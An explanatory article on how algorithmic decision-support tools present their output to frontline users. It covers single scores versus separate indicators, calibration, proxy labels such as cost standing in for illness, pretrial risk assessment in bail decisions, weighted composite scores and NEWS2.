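# One score or several indicators: designing and judging the output of algorithmic decision support

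## What decision-support tools show to frontline users

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to flag patients whose condition may worsen, banks to assess loan applications, and home-care agencies to choose which patient a nurse should see first. The frontline user is the person who acts on the output case by case, such as a nurse, social worker, judge or recruiter. Older tools apply rules that their developers collected from experts. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past records. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, a scoping review, found that AI was used mainly for clinical assessment, remote monitoring and risk prediction, and organising nurses' work.

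Whatever the method, very little reaches the user: a figure, a coloured band, a short table, perhaps a line of advice.

### From records to a decision

A decision-support tool computes a prediction from data about a case and displays the result to a person, who then decides. PREVENT, for example, is a tool for the Visiting Nurse Service of New York. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, requires a first home visit within 48 hours of referral, which may be too late for some patients who have just left hospital. *Improving Patient Prioritization During Hospital-Homecare Transition* (Zolnoori, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes how PREVENT computes a score from five items in the hospital record: the number of medications, the number of other illnesses, whether the patient has a wound or depression, and how well the patient functions day to day. The developers narrowed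 these down from more than 70 characteristics using expert nurses' ratings of example patients. The staff who schedule visits see only a field in the referral that reads "high priority" or "medium or low priority", and they set the date.

The researchers tested this on 176 patients. In one phase they computed the score but hid it from the schedulers, and in the other they showed it. High-priority patients got their first visit after 1.8 days when schedulers could see the score and after 2.2 days when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Among all patients, 11.7% were readmitted to hospital when the score was visible and 21.1% when it was hidden. Zolnoori and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that they may have adjusted too little for differences between the two groups. Seeing high-priority patients about half a day sooner is also a weak explanation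 for readmissions falling by nearly half, so the readmission result deserves more caution than the result for first visits.

People make choices at every stage of producing the figure on a nurse's screen. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes how they decide which records to use, from which years and districts, what to discard as an outlier, which method to run and how to present the result. These choices can change the answer. Meyer cites an exercise in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. About two-thirds of the teams found a statistically significant effect and the rest did not. The nurse's figure is produced in a similar way, but usually by one team, with nobody repeating the work.

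Meyer argues that a user can make a meaningful contribution only if they know things that the tool's output leaves out. They then have to decide how far to trust each source, and people trust tools both too little and too much. One review that Meyer cites found that clinicians used decision support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. For example, a scheduler might see "medium or low priority" and book a visit for the end of the week without opening the discharge letter, which mentions a fall that morning. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, uses the term and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of this tendency.

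### The vocabulary of the screen

An indicator is one figure about one aspect of a case, such as a patient's risk of falling. A composite score is one figure that combines several indicators, such as an overall need score that covers falls, medication and nutrition. Both terms have a longer history in economic statistics than in nursing. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, adds the useful condition that a composite needs an underlying model of how its parts relate to one another. Its worked example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, including patents, telephones and years of schooling, into one figure per country.

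A dashboard displays several indicators together. *Development of a Predictive Dashboard With Prescriptive Decision Support for Falls Prevention* (Silva, Wabe and colleagues, 2025) describes one built with a provider that runs 24 nursing homes in Sydney. Each resident's screen shows carers the current fall risk, the change since yesterday, the number of falls in the last six months, whether the resident takes drugs that make falls more likely, and some suggested precautions.

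A threshold is the value at which the tool's advice changes. A recommendation is an action that the tool proposes, usually because a score has crossed a threshold. For example, ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, report that experts often advise a threshold of 10%, at or above which the surgeon should perform the advanced operation rather than the conservative one. The tool would then recommend the advanced operation for a woman at 12%. The threshold reflects a judgment about harm, since choosing 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on women with benign tumours for every one on a woman with a malignant tumour. When the researchers asked clinicians in different countries for a threshold, the answers ranged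 from 5% to 40%. More data would not settle that disagreement, because the clinicians differ over how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with a missed cancer.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of falling this month, about 20 of them should fall. Calibration is easy to confuse with ranking patients correctly. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from the ADNEX model by 100. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the model's AUROC, a standard measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (ADNEX reached 0.91). But a woman at extremely high risk would now have a predicted risk below 1% and be advised against the operation she needs. A nurse needs only the right order to choose which of two patients is more likely to fall, but she needs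 a well-calibrated probability to decide whether either of them needs a visit today.

### Four things a single number can be

A 4 next to a patient's name on a screen could mean several things. It could be a predicted probability, such as a 4% chance that the patient will fall this week. It could be a rank or band based on such a probability, as on the Sydney dashboard, where stage 4 is the highest of four categories of fall risk. It could be an index that merges several indicators, as on MAPLe, a Canadian home-care scale where level 4 out of 5 means high overall priority. Or it could be a recommendation to visit within four days. Users who see only the number can't tell which of these it is, and can make serious mistakes if they guess wrong.

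A predicted probability describes only one outcome. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) made two versions of a screen for doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One showed the patient's chance of being on blood-pressure drugs 12 hours later, and the other showed the chance of death during the hospital stay. The layout was the same, but a doctor who confused the two probabilities would be worrying about the wrong outcome.

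Bands are easier to take in than percentages, but they lose information. Two residents at opposite ends of stage 3 look alike, while two just either side of a boundary look different. Many tools still use bands. *Advancing Nursing Data Integration Through a Nursing Minimum Dataset* describes a German nursing-home tool with a five-step scale for fall risk, and the child-protection screen in *Better Together?* (2025) gives each child a numbered risk category. Staff have reasons to like them. In *Simple but complex*, Dodds, Meulenbroeks and colleagues (2025) showed early versions of the Sydney dashboard to nurses, care workers and doctors, who found a prediction useful but doubted that a percentage was the best way to express it. One geriatrician wanted guidance on how to prevent the fall, "Not to know that she's got a 91% chance of falling today". Another feared that a nurse who saw 91% would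 make the resident sit still all day. A band might alarm that nurse less, but it would not tell her what to do either.

An index such as MAPLe differs from both. Hirdes, Poss and Curtin-Telegdi (2008), in *The Method for Assigning Priority Levels (MAPLe)*, built it for case managers in Ontario, who decide which home-care clients most urgently need services. It sorts clients into five levels using a dozen measures, including falls, inadequate meals, medication problems, memory and thinking, disturbed behaviour and pressure ulcers. Only 14.5% of clients in the top level, "very high", entered a nursing home within 90 days. That was ten times the rate at the lowest level, so the levels do rank clients by their risk of entering a nursing home, but the developers never meant a level as the probability of that one event. They also fitted the levels to signs of distress in family carers and to judgments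 that the client would be better off living elsewhere. The level doesn't show the reason for it. The developers put clients with quite different combinations of physical, mental and behavioural problems into the top level because a similar share of each group, 32% to 34%, were judged better off elsewhere.

A numerical recommendation can be shown without a probability. A recommended dose of fluid, for example, is both a number and an instruction. Sivaraman and colleagues treat the risk score and the recommended plan as separate kinds of information, two of the eight that they tested, but one of their prototypes shows how risk scores can imply a recommendation. A doctor picks a treatment and sees the patient's estimated risk under it. If the risk is clearly lower under one treatment than under the others, the doctor can infer a recommendation that the screen never shows. An index can also become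 a recommendation. Shared Health's *Supporting Person Centered Care and Placement* (2025), a two-page guide for doctors in the Canadian province of Manitoba, explains that MAPLe levels 4 and 5 indicate higher needs. If an agency offered places only from level 4 upward, it would turn the index into a recommendation, even though the scores stayed the same.

In the United States, what the number means can also affect how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on which decision-support tools count as medical devices. In the 2022 version, the FDA classed a risk score for a specific disease as a specific medical output, so software that produced one failed a condition for exemption. The FDA deleted that statement from the new version, according to the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.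 Software with a single output still fails the condition, on the blog's reading, but the agency has chosen not to regulate it and could reverse that decision.

Critics of single scores often focus on indexes and overlook plain probabilities, which are also narrow. A predicted probability of falling covers only one outcome, so however well calibrated it is, the user cannot learn from it whether the patient is eating. An index is narrow because it merges several outcomes into one figure. It may include eating, but the user cannot see whether food, falls or tablets pushed the figure up. The designer of a fall-risk tool therefore has to predict more outcomes, while the designer of an index has to show the user the components it already contains.

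### Two patients and one nurse

In an invented example, a community nurse must choose which of two older patients to visit first. Her tool rates each patient from 0 to 100 on fall risk, medication errors and poor nutrition, and a higher rating means greater need. Patient A has 90 for falls, 10 for medication errors and 20 for nutrition. Patient B has 40 on all three. The ratings are not probabilities, so A's 90 does not mean a 90% chance of a fall.

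Sensible nurses could disagree about whether to see A or B first. One might choose A, because a fall could happen this morning and a broken hip is hard to recover from. Another might choose B, who has problems in every area and may be heading for a hospital admission without setting off any single alarm. The choice will depend partly on which screen the nurse sees.

| Version of the screen | Patient A | Patient B |
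|---|---|---|
| One score | One overall figure | One overall figure |
| Three indicators | Falls 90, medication errors 10, nutrition 20 | Falls 40, medication errors 40, nutrition 40 |
| Both | The overall figure, with 90, 10 and 20 beneath it | The overall figure, with 40, 40 and 40 beneath it |

If a frontline worker choosing between two patients sees one score for each, she will most likely go to the patient with the higher score. The score's designers have already decided how much a fall counts against a missed meal, and she may not know how. If she sees three indicators for each patient instead, she has to compare six figures and weigh them herself, perhaps differently from one day to the next. Hirdes and colleagues built MAPLe partly because case managers' unaided judgments vary from one person to the next and, for the same person, over time. If she sees both the score and the indicators,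 she can use the indicators to question the score, but she has to decide what to do when the score is higher for one patient and her own reading of the indicators points to the other.

The combined version exists in practice. Shared Health's *Navigating the Application Assessment for LTC with interRAI HC* (2025), a reference sheet for Manitoba's long-term care staff, lists eleven other measures alongside MAPLe, including measures of aggression, pain, cognition and the burden on family carers. The invented case is simpler because the nurse's three ratings share one scale. On the Manitoba sheet, a 4 means excruciating pain on the pain scale, the top of the "mild to moderate" range for aggression, and moderate to severe impairment for cognition.

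Whoever designs the nurse's screen has to decide what to combine, how to lay out what stays separate, and how to show doubt. The first decision includes whether falls, medication and nutrition belong in a single figure at all, and who decides how much each counts. Layout matters because the order, grouping and colour of six numbers affect which of them the nurse notices. Showing doubt matters because Patient A's 10 for medication errors might mean that A takes every tablet on time, or that nobody has updated the record since the last prescription changed. The family doctors whom Dodds and colleagues interviewed described such outdated records as routine, and all three versions of the screen would show the same 10 in either case.

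## Choosing which outcomes the tool should predict

The nurse's screen has ratings for falls, medication errors and nutrition because somebody chose to predict those outcomes and left out others, such as loneliness or a daughter's exhaustion. A better screen layout cannot make up for an outcome that was left out. A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. Often there is no direct record of what people care about, such as health, so developers use a proxy, which is something in the records that usually rises and falls with it.

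### When cost stood in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the next, and its developers left race out of the data. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their family doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

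The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a calibration check against cost would have shown little wrong. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients. For the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination in the doctor's office. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost accurately would underrate how ill Black patients were.

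To estimate the effect, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This simulation raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label would probably raise the share less, because the swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The researchers also trained three models, identical except for the label, and compared the 3% of patients each scored highest.

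| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly in how much cost or illness they capture, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Developers who compared only accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the label.

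The doctors who saw the scores corrected little of this, although they also saw information from each patient's record. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the model and its data but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Combining the two aims in one score removed much of the bias here because the old label had covered only cost, but someone still had to decide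 how much weight to give each aim.

### Why a high risk is not a reason to act

Health systems that used the algorithm also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme, and choosing a better label does not remove that assumption.

Suppose a nurse can visit patients at home to review their medicines and remove hazards. Patient C has a 60% chance of a serious fall this year, and a visit would lower it to 58%, because C's falls come from a nerve disease. Patient D has a 30% chance, and a visit would lower it to 10%, because most of the danger comes from a sleeping tablet and a loose rug. A nurse following a list sorted by risk would visit C first, even though visiting 100 patients like D would spare 20 of them a serious fall, compared with 2 for patients like C.

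Sorting by risk is sometimes right. If the visit cut everyone's risk by a third, C would gain 20 percentage points and D only 10. But an ordinary risk model can't show whether the visit helps high-risk people most. The most direct way to find out is to offer help at random to people at different levels of risk. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes such a trial in Johnson County, in the United States. Each month a model ranks by risk the people who have been in the county jail in the past three years, and a crisis team contacts 100 people drawn from three tiers of the ranking. The team does not know who comes from which tier, so it cannot try harder with one tier than another. Comparing each tier with its own control group shows whether outreach helps most where risk is highest.

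Better measures of a score's usefulness do not remove the problem. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) argue that neither good ranking nor good calibration shows whether acting on a score is better than treating everyone or no one. They build scores that maximise net benefit, which is the share of people the tool rightly flags minus p/(1 − p) times the share it wrongly flags, where p is the threshold for acting. At the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours, a wrong flag therefore counts one-ninth as much as a right one. Net benefit includes the harm of acting needlessly, which accuracy leaves out, but it counts a flag as right whenever the person would have had the bad outcome without help. Flagging C therefore counts as a success 60% of the time, although the visit prevents almost nothing.

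### The triage score

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose predicting what would happen under each possible decision. In their example, a US judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person until the case is heard or to require cash bail, a sum the person must pay to go free. With two decisions and two possible outcomes under each, everyone falls into one of four groups.

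| Group | If released without bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A triage score gives the probability that a person belongs to each of four groups: "preventable" (arrested again if released, but not if bail is set), "hopeless" (arrested again either way), "safe" (not arrested again either way) and "backlash" (arrested again only if bail is set). A risk score gives only the chance of a new arrest after release, so it doesn't separate the preventable group from the hopeless group, or the safe group from the backlash group. Bail prevents a new arrest only in the preventable group.

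The designer then attaches a utility, a number for how good or bad the result is, to each decision in each group. In a simplified version, a bad outcome without intervention costs 1, the intervention itself costs c, and a bad outcome despite the intervention costs d. If the risk is p₀ without the intervention and p₁ with it, the expected gain from intervening is p₀ − d·p₁ − c. A risk score corresponds to d = 0, which means that a bad outcome costs nothing once somebody has intervened. Take the two patients again, with c = 0.1:

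| Cost of a fall after a visit (d) | Gain from visiting C | Gain from visiting D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk score) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

The order reverses when d passes 0.625. For a nurse, d should surely be 1, since a broken hip is as bad after a visit as without one. Imai and colleagues allow lower values because a new arrest may look worse for a judge who released the person than for one who set bail. That difference is in how much blame the judge may get, and a designer should think hard before building it into a tool.

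The full version adds regret, an extra loss when the alternative decision would have turned out well. Regret makes cash bail worse for a safe person than for someone whose new arrest it prevents, even though neither is arrested again.

Nobody can observe the same person both released and held to bail, so the sizes of the four groups remain unknown. The drop in C's risk from 60% to 58% could mean that visits prevent falls in 2 patients in 100 and harm none, or that they prevent falls in 12 and cause them in 10 who would have been fine. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that utility is the sum of two parts, one for what happened and one for what would have happened otherwise, with no extra term for particular combinations. The calculation then needs only the risk under each decision. However, the assumption prevents a designer from adding a special penalty for harming someone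 who would otherwise have been fine, which many doctors would want to do.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Imai and colleagues tried the framework on data about the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, an organisation that supports courts using the tool, lists nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Different subsets of these factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes/no flag for a new violent arrest.

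The three results all inform one decision, release, and each relies on a proxy. An arrest depends on where the police are looking as well as on what a person did. Utah's staff guide defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing for which a court issues a warrant. The violence flag also discards detail, because the judge never sees the six-point scale behind it. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the rate of new violent arrests in the data behind the tool rose from 1.3% at the bottom of that scale to 11.1% at the top, so even there about eight people in nine had no new violent arrest. In the same data, the rate of all new arrests rose from 10% at score 1 to 55% at score 6.

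APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts to combine the three results into one score. Judges still usually receive a single recommendation, because each jurisdiction writes a framework that matches scores to conditions of release. Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework Standard* (2018) is a grid with the court-appearance score down the side and the new-arrest score across the top. Someone who scores 5 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest is placed at the same level as someone who scores 2 and 4, and both get two phone contacts a month and a court reminder. The reminder makes obvious sense for the person likely to miss court, but less sense for the person likely to face a new arrest. Anyone can see which combinations a grid's makers treated as equal, which is an advantage over a weighted formula. But Utah's grid has no row or column for the violence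 flag, so a judge who follows the grid alone ignores it.

The scores also don't account for how serious the current charge is. In an example from APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a person with no criminal record who is charged with a first-degree violent offense scores very low. Many jurisdictions therefore add rules based on the charge. In Utah Courts' *A Guide to Manually Calculating a Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018), charges on one list raise the recommendation by one level, and charges on another raise it straight to the top level. At that level, the framework recommends detention without bail if the law allows it, or the strictest conditions, possibly with cash bail. APPR's 2022 guidance says that a framework should never include detention or financial conditions.

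### What happened when judges saw it

Imai and colleagues analyse a trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The judges had the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal history they looked up. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, they also saw the PSA and its recommendation. For the other half, the researchers knew the recommendation but the judges did not. The analysis covers 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest in the study, and treats the recommendation as either release without conditions or something stricter.

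| Recommendation and decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release without conditions recommended, judge set no cash bail | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release without conditions recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Stricter option recommended, judge set no cash bail | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Stricter option recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Among people for whom the PSA recommended release without conditions, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases when they could not see the recommendation and 72% when they could. The PSA therefore made judges more lenient, but they still overrode it in most of these cases. Based on the arrest rates that Imai and colleagues report, about 16% of people were arrested again within two years when the PSA was hidden and 17% when it was shown. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with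 a true rise of two points.

Judges may have overridden the tool because they cared about things it does not measure. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* found that judges who depart from such tools often give more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Judges also differed in how often they followed release recommendations, with 15% doing so less than 40% of the time and 22% more than 70% of the time.

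An earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a weaker result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that showing judges the PSA had a negligible average effect on their decisions, although they became more lenient towards women. The *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, by the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard, which ran the trial, describes moderate changes in the direction of the recommendations. Both findings can be true, because harsher decisions for high scorers and milder ones for low scorers would cancel out in an average.

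Comparing arrest rates cannot show whether bail itself helps. Among people in the hidden group for whom the tool recommended release, 14.0% of those given cash bail had a new arrest, against 9.8% of those released without it. Bail might lead to more arrests, for example by making people lose their jobs, or judges might have identified the riskier people and set bail for them. To separate these explanations, Imai and colleagues assume that, among cases that look alike on everything in the file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the person would behave under either decision. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers had the same files as the judges, but it still requires that their language model captured what mattered to the judge in the officer's statement. They also assume that every kind of case had some chance of either decision, and that the PSA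 affects defendants only through the judge. The latter is plausible where nobody attends a hearing.

Under those assumptions, Imai and colleagues varied the utilities. The more heavily they penalized cash bail, the wider the range of other values for which judges did better with the PSA than without it. A small amount of regret widened the range further, and larger amounts added less. They also looked for the best simple rule under each set of utilities. With a little regret, that rule used much less cash bail once a missed court date after bail carried a penalty, which is zero in a risk score. Data from one trial thus supported different policies depending on the utilities chosen. They leave that choice to decision-makers and have not built a triage score for judges to use.

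### Listing the aims and finding the gaps

Few teams will have evidence from a randomized trial for their first version, but they can still find out what their indicators leave out before they design a screen.

1. Write down the decision and every action open to the user, including doing nothing.
2. List what a good decision would achieve, before looking at what the records contain. Ask frontline users and the people whom the decision affects, and include harms that the action itself can cause.
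3. Beside each aim, write the exact recorded event that the tool predicts, if there is one. Ask who would be missing from that record or look better in it than they are.
4. Note which action each prediction assumes, and whether anything shows how the risk would change under another action.
5. Mark each aim as covered, covered only by a proxy, or not covered.

For bail and the PSA, the list might look like this.

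| Aim | What the PSA offers | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The person comes to court | Score from 1 to 6 for a warrant after a missed hearing | Proxy |
| The person commits no crime | Score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest | Proxy |
| Nobody gets hurt | Yes/no flag for a new violent arrest | Proxy |
| The response fits the gravity of the charge | Nothing in the scores; some local rules | Not covered |
| Nobody stays in jail needlessly | Nothing | Not covered |
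| The person keeps a job and a home | Nothing | Not covered |
| Bail or supervision changes the outcome | Nothing | Not covered |

The researchers who evaluated the PSA in Dane County counted days in jail, but the PSA does not give the judge an estimate of them. Since people who see a risk figure tend to weigh risk more heavily, judges are likely to give less weight to an aim that has no figure, such as limiting time in jail.

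A team can sometimes fill a gap with data it already holds, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they added illness to a label based only on cost. Before adopting a new label, the team should check whether people with equal scores differ by group on a second measure, since this kind of comparison revealed the racial gap. Where no usable data exist, the team should leave that aim for the user to judge and name it on the screen. The nurse's display could include a line under the three ratings: "Not assessed: loneliness, strain on the family, whether a visit would help."

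## Finding out what a composite score hides

Suppose a manager asks for one overall need score so that the nurse can see the patients with the greatest need first. The designers already have ratings for falls, medication errors and nutrition, and the obvious way to combine them is a weighted average. Calculating it takes two steps, and both involve judgments about patients that look like technical settings.

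### The weighted sum, step by step

The raw indicators come in different units. Falls might start as a probability, medication errors as missed doses per month, and nutrition as the share of body weight lost in six months. The first step puts them all on a scale from 0 to 100:

x = 100 × (raw value − low end) / (high end − low end)

The designer chooses which weight losses count as 0 and 100. If no weight loss counts as 0 and a loss of 20% counts as 100, Patient A, who has lost 4%, gets a nutrition rating of 20, and Patient B, who has lost 8%, gets 40.

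The second step multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁ is the rating for falls, x₂ for medication errors and x₃ for nutrition, and the weights add up to 1. As before, A's ratings are 90, 10 and 20, and B's are all 40.

| Weights (falls, medication, nutrition) | Patient A | Patient B | First visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 30 + 3.3 + 6.7 = 40 | 40 | Tie |
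| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 45 + 3 + 4 = 52 | 40 | A |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 18 + 5 + 6 = 29 | 40 | B |

The order changes between the second and third rows although nothing about the patients does. This is called a rank reversal. A comes first whenever 50w₁ is greater than 30w₂ + 20w₃. This is always true if the weight on falls (w₁) is above 0.375 and never true if it is below 0.286. Between those values, it depends on how the remaining weight is split between w₂ and w₃. About 45% of all possible weightings put A first.

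The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their indicators. With weights of 0.5 for falls and 0.2 for nutrition, one point of fall risk counts as much as 2.5 points of poor nutrition. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the amount of one indicator needed to keep the score the same after a one-unit loss in another. In a weighted sum the rate is constant, so a rise in fall risk from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 80 to 90. The score therefore allows full compensation, meaning that a good value on any indicator can offset a bad value on any other, however bad.

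Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* that weights express trade-offs when a rule lets indicators offset each other, and relative importance only when it doesn't. Many people read weights as importance in both cases. A weighted sum lets indicators offset each other, so a designer who needs weights for one should ask nurses about trade-offs instead of asking how important falls are. The designer could ask, "If a patient's fall rating dropped by 10 points, how far would the nutrition rating have to rise for you to be as worried as before?"

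The exchange rate also depends on the scale. Suppose the designers decide that a weight loss of 10%, rather than 20%, should count as 100. A's nutrition rating rises to 40 and B's to 80. The indicators still have equal weights, but A now scores 47 and B 53 instead of tying, because each percentage point of weight loss counts twice as much as before. Readers therefore learn very little from a list of weights unless they also know which values score 0 and 100 on each scale.

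### What other rules allow

A weighted average is one member of a family, the generalised mean. With weights that add up to 1, it is:

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + w₃x₃ᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much compensation the rule allows. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted ratings is the cube root of their product. The score approaches the lowest rating as p falls without limit, and the highest as p rises without limit.

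| Rule, with equal weights | Patient A | Patient B | What can offset what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 | 40 | Any rating offsets any other at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | 26 | 40 | A low rating pulls the score down strongly, and high ratings make up for it only at a growing cost |
| Highest rating | 90 | 40 | Nothing offsets the worst problem, and the other problems count for nothing |

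The UN's Human Development Index uses a geometric mean to stop countries from making up for poor health with high income. The same formula has the opposite effect on the nurse's screen, because high values there are bad, whereas on the index they are good. At A's ratings, one point on medication errors counts as much as nine points on falls, and if A took every tablet correctly and scored 0 on medication errors, the overall need would be 0 however likely a fall was. To get the intended effect, the designers would first have to subtract each rating from 100. A's 90, 10 and 20 would become 10, 90 and 80, with a geometric mean of 42, and B's would become 60, 60 and 60. Subtracting these means from 100 gives an overall need of 58 for A and 40 for B. A team that borrows a formula from another field should check whether high values mean the same thing in both.

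Taking the highest rating has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the other ratings. B scores 40, the same as a patient rated 40 for falls who has no other problem, and A scores 90, the same as a patient rated 90 on all three.

Doctors use the Glasgow Coma Scale at the bedside after a brain injury, adding points for eye opening, speech and movement. In Corrente and colleagues' examples, one patient opens his eyes only to pain but speaks in confused sentences and pulls away from pain. Another opens his eyes unprompted but speaks in inappropriate words and bends his limbs abnormally. Both score 10 and are classed as "moderate". The sum also implicitly gives movement more weight than eye opening. Movement has six levels and can shift the total by five points, while eye opening has four and can shift it by only three.

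Corrente and colleagues propose if-then rules, which software derives from classified cases, to replace or explain such sums. One rule puts any patient whose movement is no better than abnormal extension in the severe class. Such rules have no weights, and a user can see why a patient was put in a class. However, they reproduce whatever judgments went into the classified cases, and it took seven rules to cover 21 patients with three test results each.

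### When merging loses little, and when it loses a lot

If one patient has a higher rating than another on every indicator, no set of positive weights can reverse their order. The order can reverse only for a pair like A and B, where each patient is worse off than the other on at least one indicator. Such pairs are rare when the indicators rise and fall together, so the choice of formula matters less. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on an invented set of ten countries and found that most methods gave similar rankings. The rankings differed mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles and for methods that take their weights from the data.

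Some indicators are signs of a single underlying condition, as several survey questions might all reflect low mood, and dropping one changes little. Others are separate parts of what the designer wants to measure, and dropping one changes the meaning of the score. The nurse's ratings are mostly of the second kind. Frailty may raise all three, but a loose rug, a muddled pillbox and an empty fridge need different visits from different people. Even if the ratings were closely correlated and the merged score ranked patients correctly, the nurse couldn't tell from it what help each patient needed.

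Friebel and Steventon's *Composite measures of health care quality* discusses a Dutch analysis of over half a million patients in 95 hospitals. For some conditions, a composite of deaths, readmissions and long stays ranked hospitals more reliably than any of the three alone, because counts of rare events such as deaths vary a lot by chance. But the same editorial warns that the parts can cancel each other out. When a hospital saves more of its sickest patients, more of them are readmitted, and a score that combines deaths with readmissions may hardly change.

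### NEWS2: a sum with an alarm for extremes

UK hospitals use a composite score that deals openly with part of this problem. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), helps staff notice patients whose condition is getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians built it from six observations that staff already record: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each scores from 0 to 3 depending on how far it is from normal, and patients who need extra oxygen get 2 more points. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment.

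The College argues for adding the scores because a serious disturbance in one vital sign rarely occurs alone. A fever, for example, usually comes with a faster pulse or faster breathing. Since these indicators tend to change together, a sum should lose little information. To catch the exceptions, a score of 3 on any single measurement, printed in red on the chart, triggers a review whatever the total.

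Under the scoring table in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, a patient who takes 26 breaths a minute (3 points) and is otherwise normal has a total of 3. A second patient who takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points), with an oxygen saturation of 95% (1 point) and a systolic pressure of 105 (1 point), has a total of 4. Ranking by total would put the second patient first. But under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), nurses check the first patient at least hourly and tell the medical team, while they check the second every four to six hours.

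The strength of the alarm is a design choice too. In the original version, a 3 on any single indicator had the same effect as a total of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient records then showed that, compared with acting on totals of 5 or more, acting on every single 3 would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. The College kept the alarm but lowered its level.

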